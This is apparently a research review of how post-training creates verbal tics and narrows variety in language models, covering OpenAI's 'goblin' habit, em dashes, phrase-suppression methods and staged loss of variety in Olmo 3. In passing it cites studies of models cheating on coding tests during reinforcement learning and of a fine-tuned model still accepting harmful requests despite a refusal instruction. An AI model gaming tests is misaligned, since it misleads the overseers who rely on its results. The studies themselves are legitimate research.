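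Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler route because it trains a model to match its examples. If 20% of the examples open with praise, the model that matches them best will open with praise 20% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can move variety towards a target both in models that start out too varied and in those that start out not varied enough. But if the examples are all alike, the model's responses will be too.

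## Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, usually as a metaphor for a small nuisance. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces this to a reward for playful writing. The goblin habit is the best-documented case of a tic (a word, phrase or construction that a model uses far more often than the context calls for) spreading from one release to the next.

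The models' goblin references increased and were corrected late, but that is not in itself a reversal. OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so it presumably wanted fewer goblins rather than none. It would be a reversal if a later model avoided the word even where it belongs, such as in answering a question about fantasy games.

### Early signs

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

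A 175% rise made the word 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so it may still have been rare. If "goblin" had appeared in 1 answer in 10,000, it would now appear in fewer than 3 in 10,000, and most people would never see it. No evaluation score fell and no training measurement jumped, so OpenAI had no warning from either. By the formula for ideal tuning, a reward advantage of 0.05 is enough for a change of this size when β is 0.05.

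The habit became easy to notice with GPT-5.4. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained that ChatGPT now said "goblin" in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. One example was "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". The post linked to Reddit threads with the same complaint, and one person replied that they were seeing "goblin" and "gremlin" about once an hour. However, users who had never seen ChatGPT use the word had little reason to join in.

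### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI investigated again and found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In its system prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

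The prompt explains part of the difference, because a model told to be playful will use more playful images. But the word had also become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs a model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some subjects might lead to both more goblins and higher scores, even if mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward.

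The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score outputs that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This figure measures how widespread the bias was, but not how large.

OpenAI did not explain why the reward favoured creatures. Someone replying to pants2 suggested that such metaphors pack a lot of meaning into one word, since engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine" when something fails unpredictably. That could make a goblin metaphor appealing in any single answer, but a reward that scores one answer at a time does not account for how many the same user has already seen.

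### How the goblins spread

A third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the behavior was spreading, the company tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, they would also have roughly tripled without it, perhaps from 0.02% to 0.06%.

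OpenAI concluded that the wider habit had probably come from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise is good evidence, but something else in the same training run could have increased both rates. Training another copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

OpenAI also described how the habit could feed on itself:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
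2. Some of the answers that score well contain goblins.
3. Training makes similar answers more likely, so goblins become more common in the model's outputs.
4. Developers use some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their goblins, and produces still more of them.

A small advantage at the fourth step can compound over repeated rounds of training. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers mention goblins, and that the developer keeps 75% of those answers as training examples but only 50% of the others. Goblins then appear in 3% of the examples. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its training examples do, and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches 13% after five rounds.

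The fourth step can also teach the model to mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt, if a developer pairs goblin-filled answers with ordinary prompts. OpenAI did not say how it had paired its examples, but it found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

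In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests of how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, with the same system prompt before every example, and then tried other prompts. When they taught the habit only under particular system prompts, it appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others. They also tested the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit was again mostly limited to the training prompt.

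The habit spread much further when the model had first learned it without a system prompt. After that first round of training, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. A second round, under one particular prompt, raised this to 68.0%, even though the same round had hardly spread the habit in a fresh model. So once goblins are part of a model's default behaviour, further training of a single personality can make them more common under other prompts too.

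The habit could therefore plausibly have spread from Nerdy to the rest of ChatGPT through the reused examples. However, the experiment differs from OpenAI's training because the researchers taught the habit by example, whereas OpenAI rewarded it through reinforcement learning. The 0.4% figure also doesn't rule out some direct spread. Models seldom mention goblins unprompted, so even 0.4% could be many times the normal rate, and OpenAI had measured growth relative to the earlier rate.

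Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit the habit's spread to other prompts. When they trained models under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 39.4% of answers under other prompts in Qwen3-4B and 50.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. They then added a KL penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no added system prompt. The rates under other prompts fell to 4.5% and 6.1%, while goblins remained at least as common under the training prompt. A developer could use this penalty without knowing in advance which word the model would overuse.

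Keeping a desired personality this way may be harder in reinforcement learning. When the researchers used a similar penalty there against cheating on coding tests, it nearly eliminated the cheating, both under the training prompt and elsewhere. That was a good result for them, but a developer training a Nerdy personality wants to keep some of the new behaviour.

### Why GPT-5.5 had more goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons before answering. Removing Nerdy could account for a large drop without any change to the model itself. If former Nerdy users now saw goblins only as often as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds. Someone watching only the totals might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

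OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model on 23 April. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

Employees had noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. By then OpenAI could not easily undo the training, so it added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that it was in a file OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI later published a command that Codex users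 could run to remove the instruction.

An instruction can suppress a trained habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues showed this with a more serious behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, then instructed it to refuse such requests. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none when given the same instruction.

The Codex instruction also had no effect for people who used GPT-5.5 outside Codex. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, ran the model without the instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post in which Arena confirmed from its own traffic that GPT models had been using more of these creature words.

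The delay between diagnosis and release can make a correction too weak or too strong. Suppose a released model mentions goblins in 12 of every 10,000 answers and its developer wants 3. The developer prepares a correction that cuts mentions to a quarter, which would be right for the released model but is applied to the next one. If old training examples have raised the next model's rate to 36, the correction lowers it only to 9. If the developer has already cleaned the next model's data and the rate has fallen to 3, the correction lowers it to below 1.

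GPT-5.5 resembles the first case because its data and training predated the diagnosis. The second case could arise if OpenAI kept the Codex instruction for a later model trained on filtered data. That model would then have two corrections when either alone might have been enough. In its report, OpenAI did not say when it planned to drop the instruction.

### Whether the goblins disappeared

Nobody has published a count of how often models after GPT-5.5 mention goblins. OpenAI's August account of the changes to GPT-5.6 Sol does not discuss creatures. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviews the evidence up to 1 October and reports few comparable measurements of any tic in the newest releases. For GPT-6 Astra, it cites a complaint about dense wording and a review that found repeated explanations in one writing task. OpenAI's notes on other GPT-6 models deal with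 stock terminology and awkward phrasing. The goblins may well have faded, since such a conspicuous habit would probably have drawn new complaints if it had continued.

There is also no good evidence that the correction made models avoid mentioning goblins where it was appropriate. The closest thing to a test is in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, which reports ten answers per question from each of several models, with and without the Codex system prompt. In one question, the models were asked for their favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", for which "goblin" is a good answer. GPT-5.2 chose it eight times and GPT-5.4 three times without the prompt, but neither chose it with the prompt.

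This looks like avoidance, but the test added the whole Codex prompt, so the effect may not have come from the line about goblins. The prompt had mixed effects on another question, which asked for a creature starting with "G". GPT-5.2's "goblin" answers fell from five to one, while GPT-5.4's rose from none to three. GPT-5.5, the model for which OpenAI wrote the instruction, never answered "goblin" to either question, with or without the prompt.

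The same tests show how easily a small check can miss a tic. They found so few goblins that the post argued against RLHF as the cause, shortly before OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time. A model that often uses goblin metaphors also may not name a goblin when asked for a creature or a favourite word.

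Nobody has documented a replacement tic either. The raccoons and pigeons don't count, because OpenAI found them alongside the goblins in data that predated the fix. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that ChatGPT had sworn without prompting in a chat about a television series. The reporter found similar stories from colleagues and in two Reddit threads. These are anecdotes, and nothing connects the swearing with the removal of goblins. To show that swearing replaced the goblins, OpenAI would have to compare models trained with and without the goblin correction and find more swearing in the corrected one.

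## Em dashes and other verbal tics

Mentions of goblins are rare, so a small test can easily miss them, but nearly every long answer contains punctuation. The em dash, a long dash that interrupts or extends a sentence, is therefore a better way to see what a model does when its developer suppresses a habit.

By 2025 many readers took the em dash as a sign that AI had written a text. Users who asked ChatGPT to stop using it often found that it carried on, according to the report *Sam Altman* on the German technology site heise. The suspicion also affected people who did their own writing. In an article from McGill University, one writer described giving up dashes, semicolons and long sentences for fear that a detector would flag the work as AI.

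In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT now obeyed users who banned em dashes in their custom instructions, the saved preferences that apply to every conversation. OpenAI confirmed that this worked only for people who asked for it, and had not announced any change to the default.

### How often models use em dashes

A later model used far fewer em dashes by default. In early 2026, for *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, usually ten per model, with no system prompt. Freeburg then repeated the task, telling the models to write flowing prose and avoid markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for eight of the models.

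| Model | No restriction | Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate of em dashes more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, then fell by 87% in GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have intended the rise, since Freeburg cites a post in which Altman acknowledged tuning it to suit users' preferences. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 11.51 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.75, so the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. Freeburg didn't test GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, so the fall could have come in one step or several.

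GPT-5.4 now uses em dashes at a lower rate than the average for eight published human essays, which was 3.23. But the essays' rates ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, and OpenAI has never said what rate it wanted, so there is no basis for calling this an overshoot.

A sentence that loses its dash needs something else in its place, usually a comma, colon, brackets or full stop. Replacing dashes this way would count as substitution only if the model began to overuse one of those marks. Freeburg didn't report how often GPT-5.4 used them.

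### Whether em dashes come from markdown

Freeburg argues that em dashes are left over from markdown. Much of the well-organised text on the web, such as software documentation on GitHub, is written in markdown, where dashes introduce list items and divide sections. A model trained on this text might learn to mark boundaries with dashes, a habit that preference tuning then strengthens or weakens. When a user forbids markdown, the model drops the headings and bullet points but can keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

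The test results partly fit this account. Forbidding markdown removed nearly all the headings, lists and bold text from every model's output. GPT-4.1 kept 86% of its em dashes and DeepSeek V3 kept 78%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 98% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost them all. When Freeburg also explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none.

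Models that used more markdown also tended to use more em dashes. The correlation across the twelve models, calculated from Freeburg's figures, is about 0.57, but several of the models came from the same company. There were also clear exceptions, such as Opus 4.6, which used many dashes and very little markdown.

The evidence about models before preference tuning is weaker still. Freeburg had access to only one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which produced four em dashes in 8,186 words. That is about 0.49 per 1,000 words, well below the human average, so its training data had not led it to overuse them.

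Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to refute, because tuning could have amplified the tendency in models that use many em dashes and suppressed it in models that use few. Models may instead have learned the habit from digitised nineteenth-century books, or raters may associate dashes with educated writing. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the large differences between companies suggest that each developer's choices matter a great deal.

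### Removing thousands of phrases at once

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, suppressed thousands of overused words and phrases and measured the side effects. To find the phrases, they had each model respond to 2,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit. They then divided the frequency of each word, and of each two- or three-word sequence, by its frequency in human writing:

overuse = frequency in the model's writing ÷ frequency in human writing

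Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as it appears in human text. The ratio is this high partly because people hardly ever write the name. The researchers counted only patterns that appeared in responses to at least three prompts, to exclude names repeated within one long story. Different models shared many habits. For example, "flickered" was among the most overused words in 66 of the 67 models they examined.

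The first remedy, the Antislop Sampler, works during generation. When the model writes a banned phrase, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and generates again from there. At full strength, it removed every banned pattern without lowering writing quality, but it made generation 69% to 96% slower.

A weaker sampler setting allows a banned word when the context requires it. Suppose a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. The sampler cuts the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but that is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural", so the model writes about the right subject.

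The researchers also trained the habit out of the model to avoid the loss of speed. They call the method final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected next token is "Elara", and the preferred ones include "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

DPO can learn from the same examples, but it raises only one preferred token at a time and keeps pushing that token further ahead of the rejected one. FTPO raises several at once, which makes it less likely that a single name will replace Elara as the default. It also stops pushing a preferred token once that token leads by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens in the vocabulary.

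The researchers trained Gemma with both methods. The writing quality scores in the table come from an AI judge, which rated short pieces and stories of about 30,000 tokens. Vocabulary variety is relative to the original model.

| Training | Patterns banned | Reduction in banned patterns | Short pieces | Long stories | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
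| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

With the longest list, DPO cut vocabulary variety by about a quarter and nearly halved the score for long stories. This is narrowing, because the model lost much of its other vocabulary along with its overused phrases. A larger β prevented most of the damage in a separate test with 1,000 banned patterns. With β at 1.0, DPO lowered quality by less than 1%, but it removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

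FTPO did about as well on Mistral Small, removing 89.5%. It removed only 66.4% on Llama 3.3 70B, because that model was easily damaged and the researchers restricted training to its final layer. All these tests used creative writing, so the results may differ for emails or technical answers.

FTPO can also go too far, and counting banned patterns alone would not show the damage. Effectively disabling the rule that stops training at a set margin increased the reduction in banned patterns from 84.5% to 98.2%, but the quality score fell from 67.9 to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words.

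Paech and colleagues don't report which new habits, if any, replaced the old ones. They expected some, since they wrote in a comment in their settings file that extra rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". But under the settings in that file, later rounds ban no newly found words or phrases.

One result suggests that substitution was limited. When the researchers compared lists of overused words and phrases, the FTPO-trained Gemma's list was closer to human authors' lists than any other model's was. However, they compared the order of the items, which doesn't show how heavily Gemma overused those at the top.

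### From dashes to "rather than"

A newer complaint is about sentences that contrast a claim with a rejected alternative, such as "a hypothesis rather than a proof". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of this kind in language technology papers. "Rather than" rose from 0.134 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer, but their combined use fell by only 0.078 per 1,000 words. Even if "rather than" replaced every lost use, that would explain less than a tenth of its rise.

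The researchers also gave three OpenAI models the same 200 titles and abstracts from 2019 and asked them to write the papers. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times. The related form "X, not Y" rose from almost zero to 0.22 and then 1.23.

This result and Freeburg's figures don't establish that OpenAI's models replaced em dashes with contrasts, though together they give that impression. Freeburg didn't count contrasts, Zamaraeva and colleagues didn't count dashes, and the models wrote short essays in one study and long papers in the other. GPT-4o is the only model in both studies, so nobody has measured em dashes and contrasts together before and after the fall in dashes.

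Contrasts may have spread separately from other tics, because raters liked them. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters in open preference datasets favoured responses containing "rather than", and that open reward models gave higher scores to sentences with such a clause. As with compliments, a phrase can improve each answer and still become tiresome when it appears everywhere. Two experienced readers found only 11.5% and 8.3% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying, but the researchers estimate that about half of those papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given reader.

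Revision provides the most direct evidence on whether models substitute one contrast for another. GPT-4o reviewed each paper's methods and evidence, and the model that had written the paper then revised it. When the researchers compared individual sentences, they found that another contrast rarely replaced a deleted "rather than". In GPT-6 Sol's papers based on the 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77, which suggests substitution, but GPT-5.6 Sol increased both.

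The reviews may also have prompted new contrasts by criticising claims as too strong. In samples of 50 uses, the share of GPT-6 Sol's "rather than" phrases that qualified or defended the paper's own claims rose from 6% in first drafts to 26% after revision. None of the prompts asked a model to avoid contrasts, so this did not test the effect of suppressing them. The researchers conjecture that if "rather than" alone were corrected, models would use another form for the same purpose.

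### Evidence from successive releases

No study has tracked the same tics over successive releases of a model and shown a new tic replacing a suppressed one. The calculation with three writing styles shows only how this could happen, since probability removed from one style must go to others.

In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) gave six models in 2026 the same essay prompts that other researchers had given six models in 2024, and found an overall shift in style between the two groups. This design would suit a study of a suppressed tic, but they measured general features such as sentence length, disclaimers and contractions. The models within a group also differed greatly. Among the 2026 models, contractions ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words, so an apparent change in "AI style" can depend on which models a study includes.

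Wu and colleagues had to rely heavily on anecdotes for the newest models. Their review covers eight developers and 28 online discussions or personal reviews. They chose these for relevance, so the review can't show how common any habit is. The research on overused words such as "delve" mostly concerns older models. The table lists some of the evidence on newer ones.

| Model | Reported behaviour | Evidence |
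|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Less sycophantic than Opus 5 (1.60 against 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10) | Anthropic's automated audit, about 4,000 investigations per model |
| Gemini 3.1 | Long explanations after a user corrects a misunderstanding | One Reddit post |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Moralising advice | One post on X |
| Grok 4.7 | Long preambles, strained metaphors and repeated explanations | Three comments in one forum thread |
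| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Invented expressions and convoluted sentences | One forum thread with mixed replies |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Identical tool calls repeated within a response | Xiaomi's own measurements |

Only the first and last rows contain measurements, and neither concerns a verbal tic. The reviewers also found praise: one user thought Opus 5.5 wrote more clearly than Opus 5, another found its prose less recognisably machine-made, and two Reddit users liked Kimi K3's prose. Few of these accounts, favourable or not, included full prompts and outputs that others could check.

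*GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, provides the clearest anecdote of a model working around a ban. A user asked several models for short scenes of dialogue, then forbade characters from constantly seizing on each other's exact words. The ban covered equivalent forms as well as particular phrases. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mostly dropped the habit, and GPT-5.2 reduced it sharply. GPT-5.6 also reduced it but kept producing variants. In one scene, a character hears that some people "need" something and answers that they "want" it, because need "belongs to another category". The user generated only one or two sets of scenes per model and setting, and judged them knowing which model had written each.

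Counts of words in published writing cover more years, but they mix the output of many models with the work of human authors and editors. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) examined 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. The drop in "delve" could mean that newer models use it less, or that authors now delete it because it is widely associated with ChatGPT. "Underscore" may have kept rising because fewer people noticed it.

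Dashes were still becoming more common in published text when Freeburg found few of them in GPT-5.4's output. On English-language web pages sampled by Pew Research Center, em dashes rose from 4.58 per 10,000 words in the second half of 2024 to 11.19 in early 2026. In American politicians' press releases, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the rate was flat through 2024 and rose in 2025. Kosch and colleagues found a similar jump in the conference papers in 2026, even when they counted every kind of dash together to rule out a change in typesetting. These increases don't contradict Freeburg's result, because people use many different models and may publish a text long after drafting it.

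## How much variety text models lose, stage by stage

Researchers test whether a model's answers have become more alike overall by sampling many answers to the same prompt and comparing them. Counting dashes or uses of the word "delve" tracks only one habit at a time.

### Measures of variety

Suppose a model writes four opening sentences for a story:

- The old man went to sea.
- An elderly sailor left harbour.
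- Some grey-haired fisherman took his boat out.
- Prices rose again on Monday.

No word appears twice, so these four sentences would score as completely different on a count of distinct words. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 with a refined version of this count, which covers sequences of one to five tokens and adjusts for length because longer texts naturally contain more distinct sequences.

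Three of the four sentences mean much the same thing, but a word count doesn't show this. An embedding model can detect it by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. If the three sailing sentences had a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with the fourth, three of the six pairs would match and the distance would be 0.5.

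The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. When outputs fall into clean groups, the formula is:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ p log p)

Here p is each group's share of the outputs. Two groups with shares of three-quarters and one-quarter give a score of 1.75, while two equal groups give 2. Real outputs overlap in meaning, so the calculation replaces the shares with the eigenvalues of the similarity table, each divided by the number of outputs.

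Karouzos and colleagues also measured logical variety, using a classifier that judges whether one output implies or contradicts another. A score near 0 means the outputs imply each other, and a score above 1 means they contradict each other more than they agree.

### Where the Olmo models lost variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues published an early measurement of this loss in 2023, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both when a model summarised one text repeatedly and when it summarised different texts. They found no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions. Later researchers attributed losses of variety to various stages of training, including DPO for stories and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning problems.

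Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages within one family of models by testing 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The Think branch reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct branch answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six other versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

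The table shows each stage's effect on embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance and averaged over the tasks.

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow, but DPO removed almost six times as much variety from Instruct as from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little left to remove from Think. If a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are probably similar too, so training on them changes little.

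The Instruct branch started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. At that point, the Think model had 38% of the original variety. Developers fine-tuned it again on different examples, which raised its variety to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused both the largest loss and the largest recovery in the study.

The training examples probably explain the difference. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models. But the Instruct examples also left out the long reasoning and added tasks such as calling software functions, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with answers from two sources and the other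 with answers from ten.

DPO and reinforcement learning also sometimes restored variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's variety from 61% to 82% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 45%. The same kind of reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's variety on most tasks. It had no KL penalty, which may have let the model return to good answers that earlier stages had suppressed.

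RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but gained much less ability than Instruct or Think. Its versions got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. Skipping two stages preserved variety partly because the model changed so little.

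The sampling temperature probably doesn't explain the losses. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, so the finished models would look even narrower compared with the base model at 1.0.

### More words, fewer ideas

On creative-writing prompts, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Its stories became more similar in meaning while their wording became more varied. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that training had made the model more varied.

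Some of the rise in vocabulary may reflect a weakness of the base model, since base models tend to repeat phrases at low temperatures. But even at a temperature of 1.0, this one's vocabulary score was 0.36, less than half of Think's, so temperature alone doesn't explain the gap.

Both finished models still scored above 1 on the logical measure, so their stories contradicted each other more often than they agreed. One story might have the sailor drown and another have him return home, though the mood and setting would be much the same.

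### Losing wrong answers

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers. To separate this drop from a loss of useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all outputs and among correct outputs only.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between all of Instruct's programs was 0.093, compared with 0.411 for the base model. For correct programs alone, the distances were 0.091 and 0.123. Nearly all of the lost variety had come from programs that didn't work, since only about a tenth of the loss remained among correct ones. The share left among correct outputs was 38% on another programming test, 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

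These percentages are approximate because the researchers could compare correct outputs only on problems a model had solved at least twice. For a weak model, those are probably the easier problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions.

Losing correct alternatives makes a model benefit less from voting, which can improve accuracy by sampling 16 answers and choosing the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model from 56.0% to 80.4%, because its mistakes were scattered while its correct answers agreed. Think gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already at 93% and partly because its answers were so alike that repeated attempts added little information. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting made every model slightly less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

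Questions on which people legitimately disagree have no set of correct answers to filter by. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, the finished Think model's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. Embedding distance can't show which views disappeared, or whether any did. Sixteen answers could defend the same position in different ways, or summarise opposing positions in similar language.

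Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore variety on most tasks, which suggests that the narrowing comes from the model's weights rather than from reasoning before it answers. Karouzos and colleagues state this conclusion for every task, but their results contain exceptions. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The distance also rose on two sets of news summaries. But the summaries got worse. On the Reddit posts, the AI judge preferred them to reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

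### Whether prompts can recover other views

A narrow default matters less if users can easily ask for something else. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from a loss of steerability. Default collapse means that a model nearly always expresses one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. A model loses steerability when it stops following instructions to express a different one.

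The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the schedule open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. The questions cover six pairs of opposing values, including individual choice against group loyalty. The researchers trained twelve copies of each model, one towards each value, and tested them on questions held back from training.

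The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows the effect of further training on a different task, in which the model only had to identify the answer that matched a stated view.

| Behaviour on new questions | Original model | After one-sided training | After identification training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
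| Followed instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identified the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The original figure for defaults is 50% because the average counts each question once for each side. The collapse occurred in both directions on all six oppositions, even when the original model had leaned the other way.

After one-sided training, the model chose the trained side on multiple-choice questions almost every time, even when instructed to choose the other. But it could still argue for the other side in its own words. An AI judge rated its free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant fully adopting the requested view. When the model was told to take the untrained side, its score fell only from 6.28 before the training to 5.12 after. The multiple-choice test therefore overstates how much variety a user would lose in an ordinary conversation.

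Dierking and colleagues didn't establish whether losing the ability to identify views causes the loss of steerability. The identification task used wording similar to the steering instructions, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other. Restoring steerability also weakened the default in some copies. In the worst case, the copy trained to favour short-term over long-term benefits did so only 35% of the time afterwards.

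The RLHF experiments tested how reward differences turn into habits. Llama chose the trained side on 52% of questions when β, the weight on the KL penalty, was 0.2, on 69% when it was 0.05, and on 90% when it was 0.02. The researchers then simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions. With β at 0.001, the model still chose the majority side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous preferences. When they reversed 45% of the preferences, this fell to 70%.

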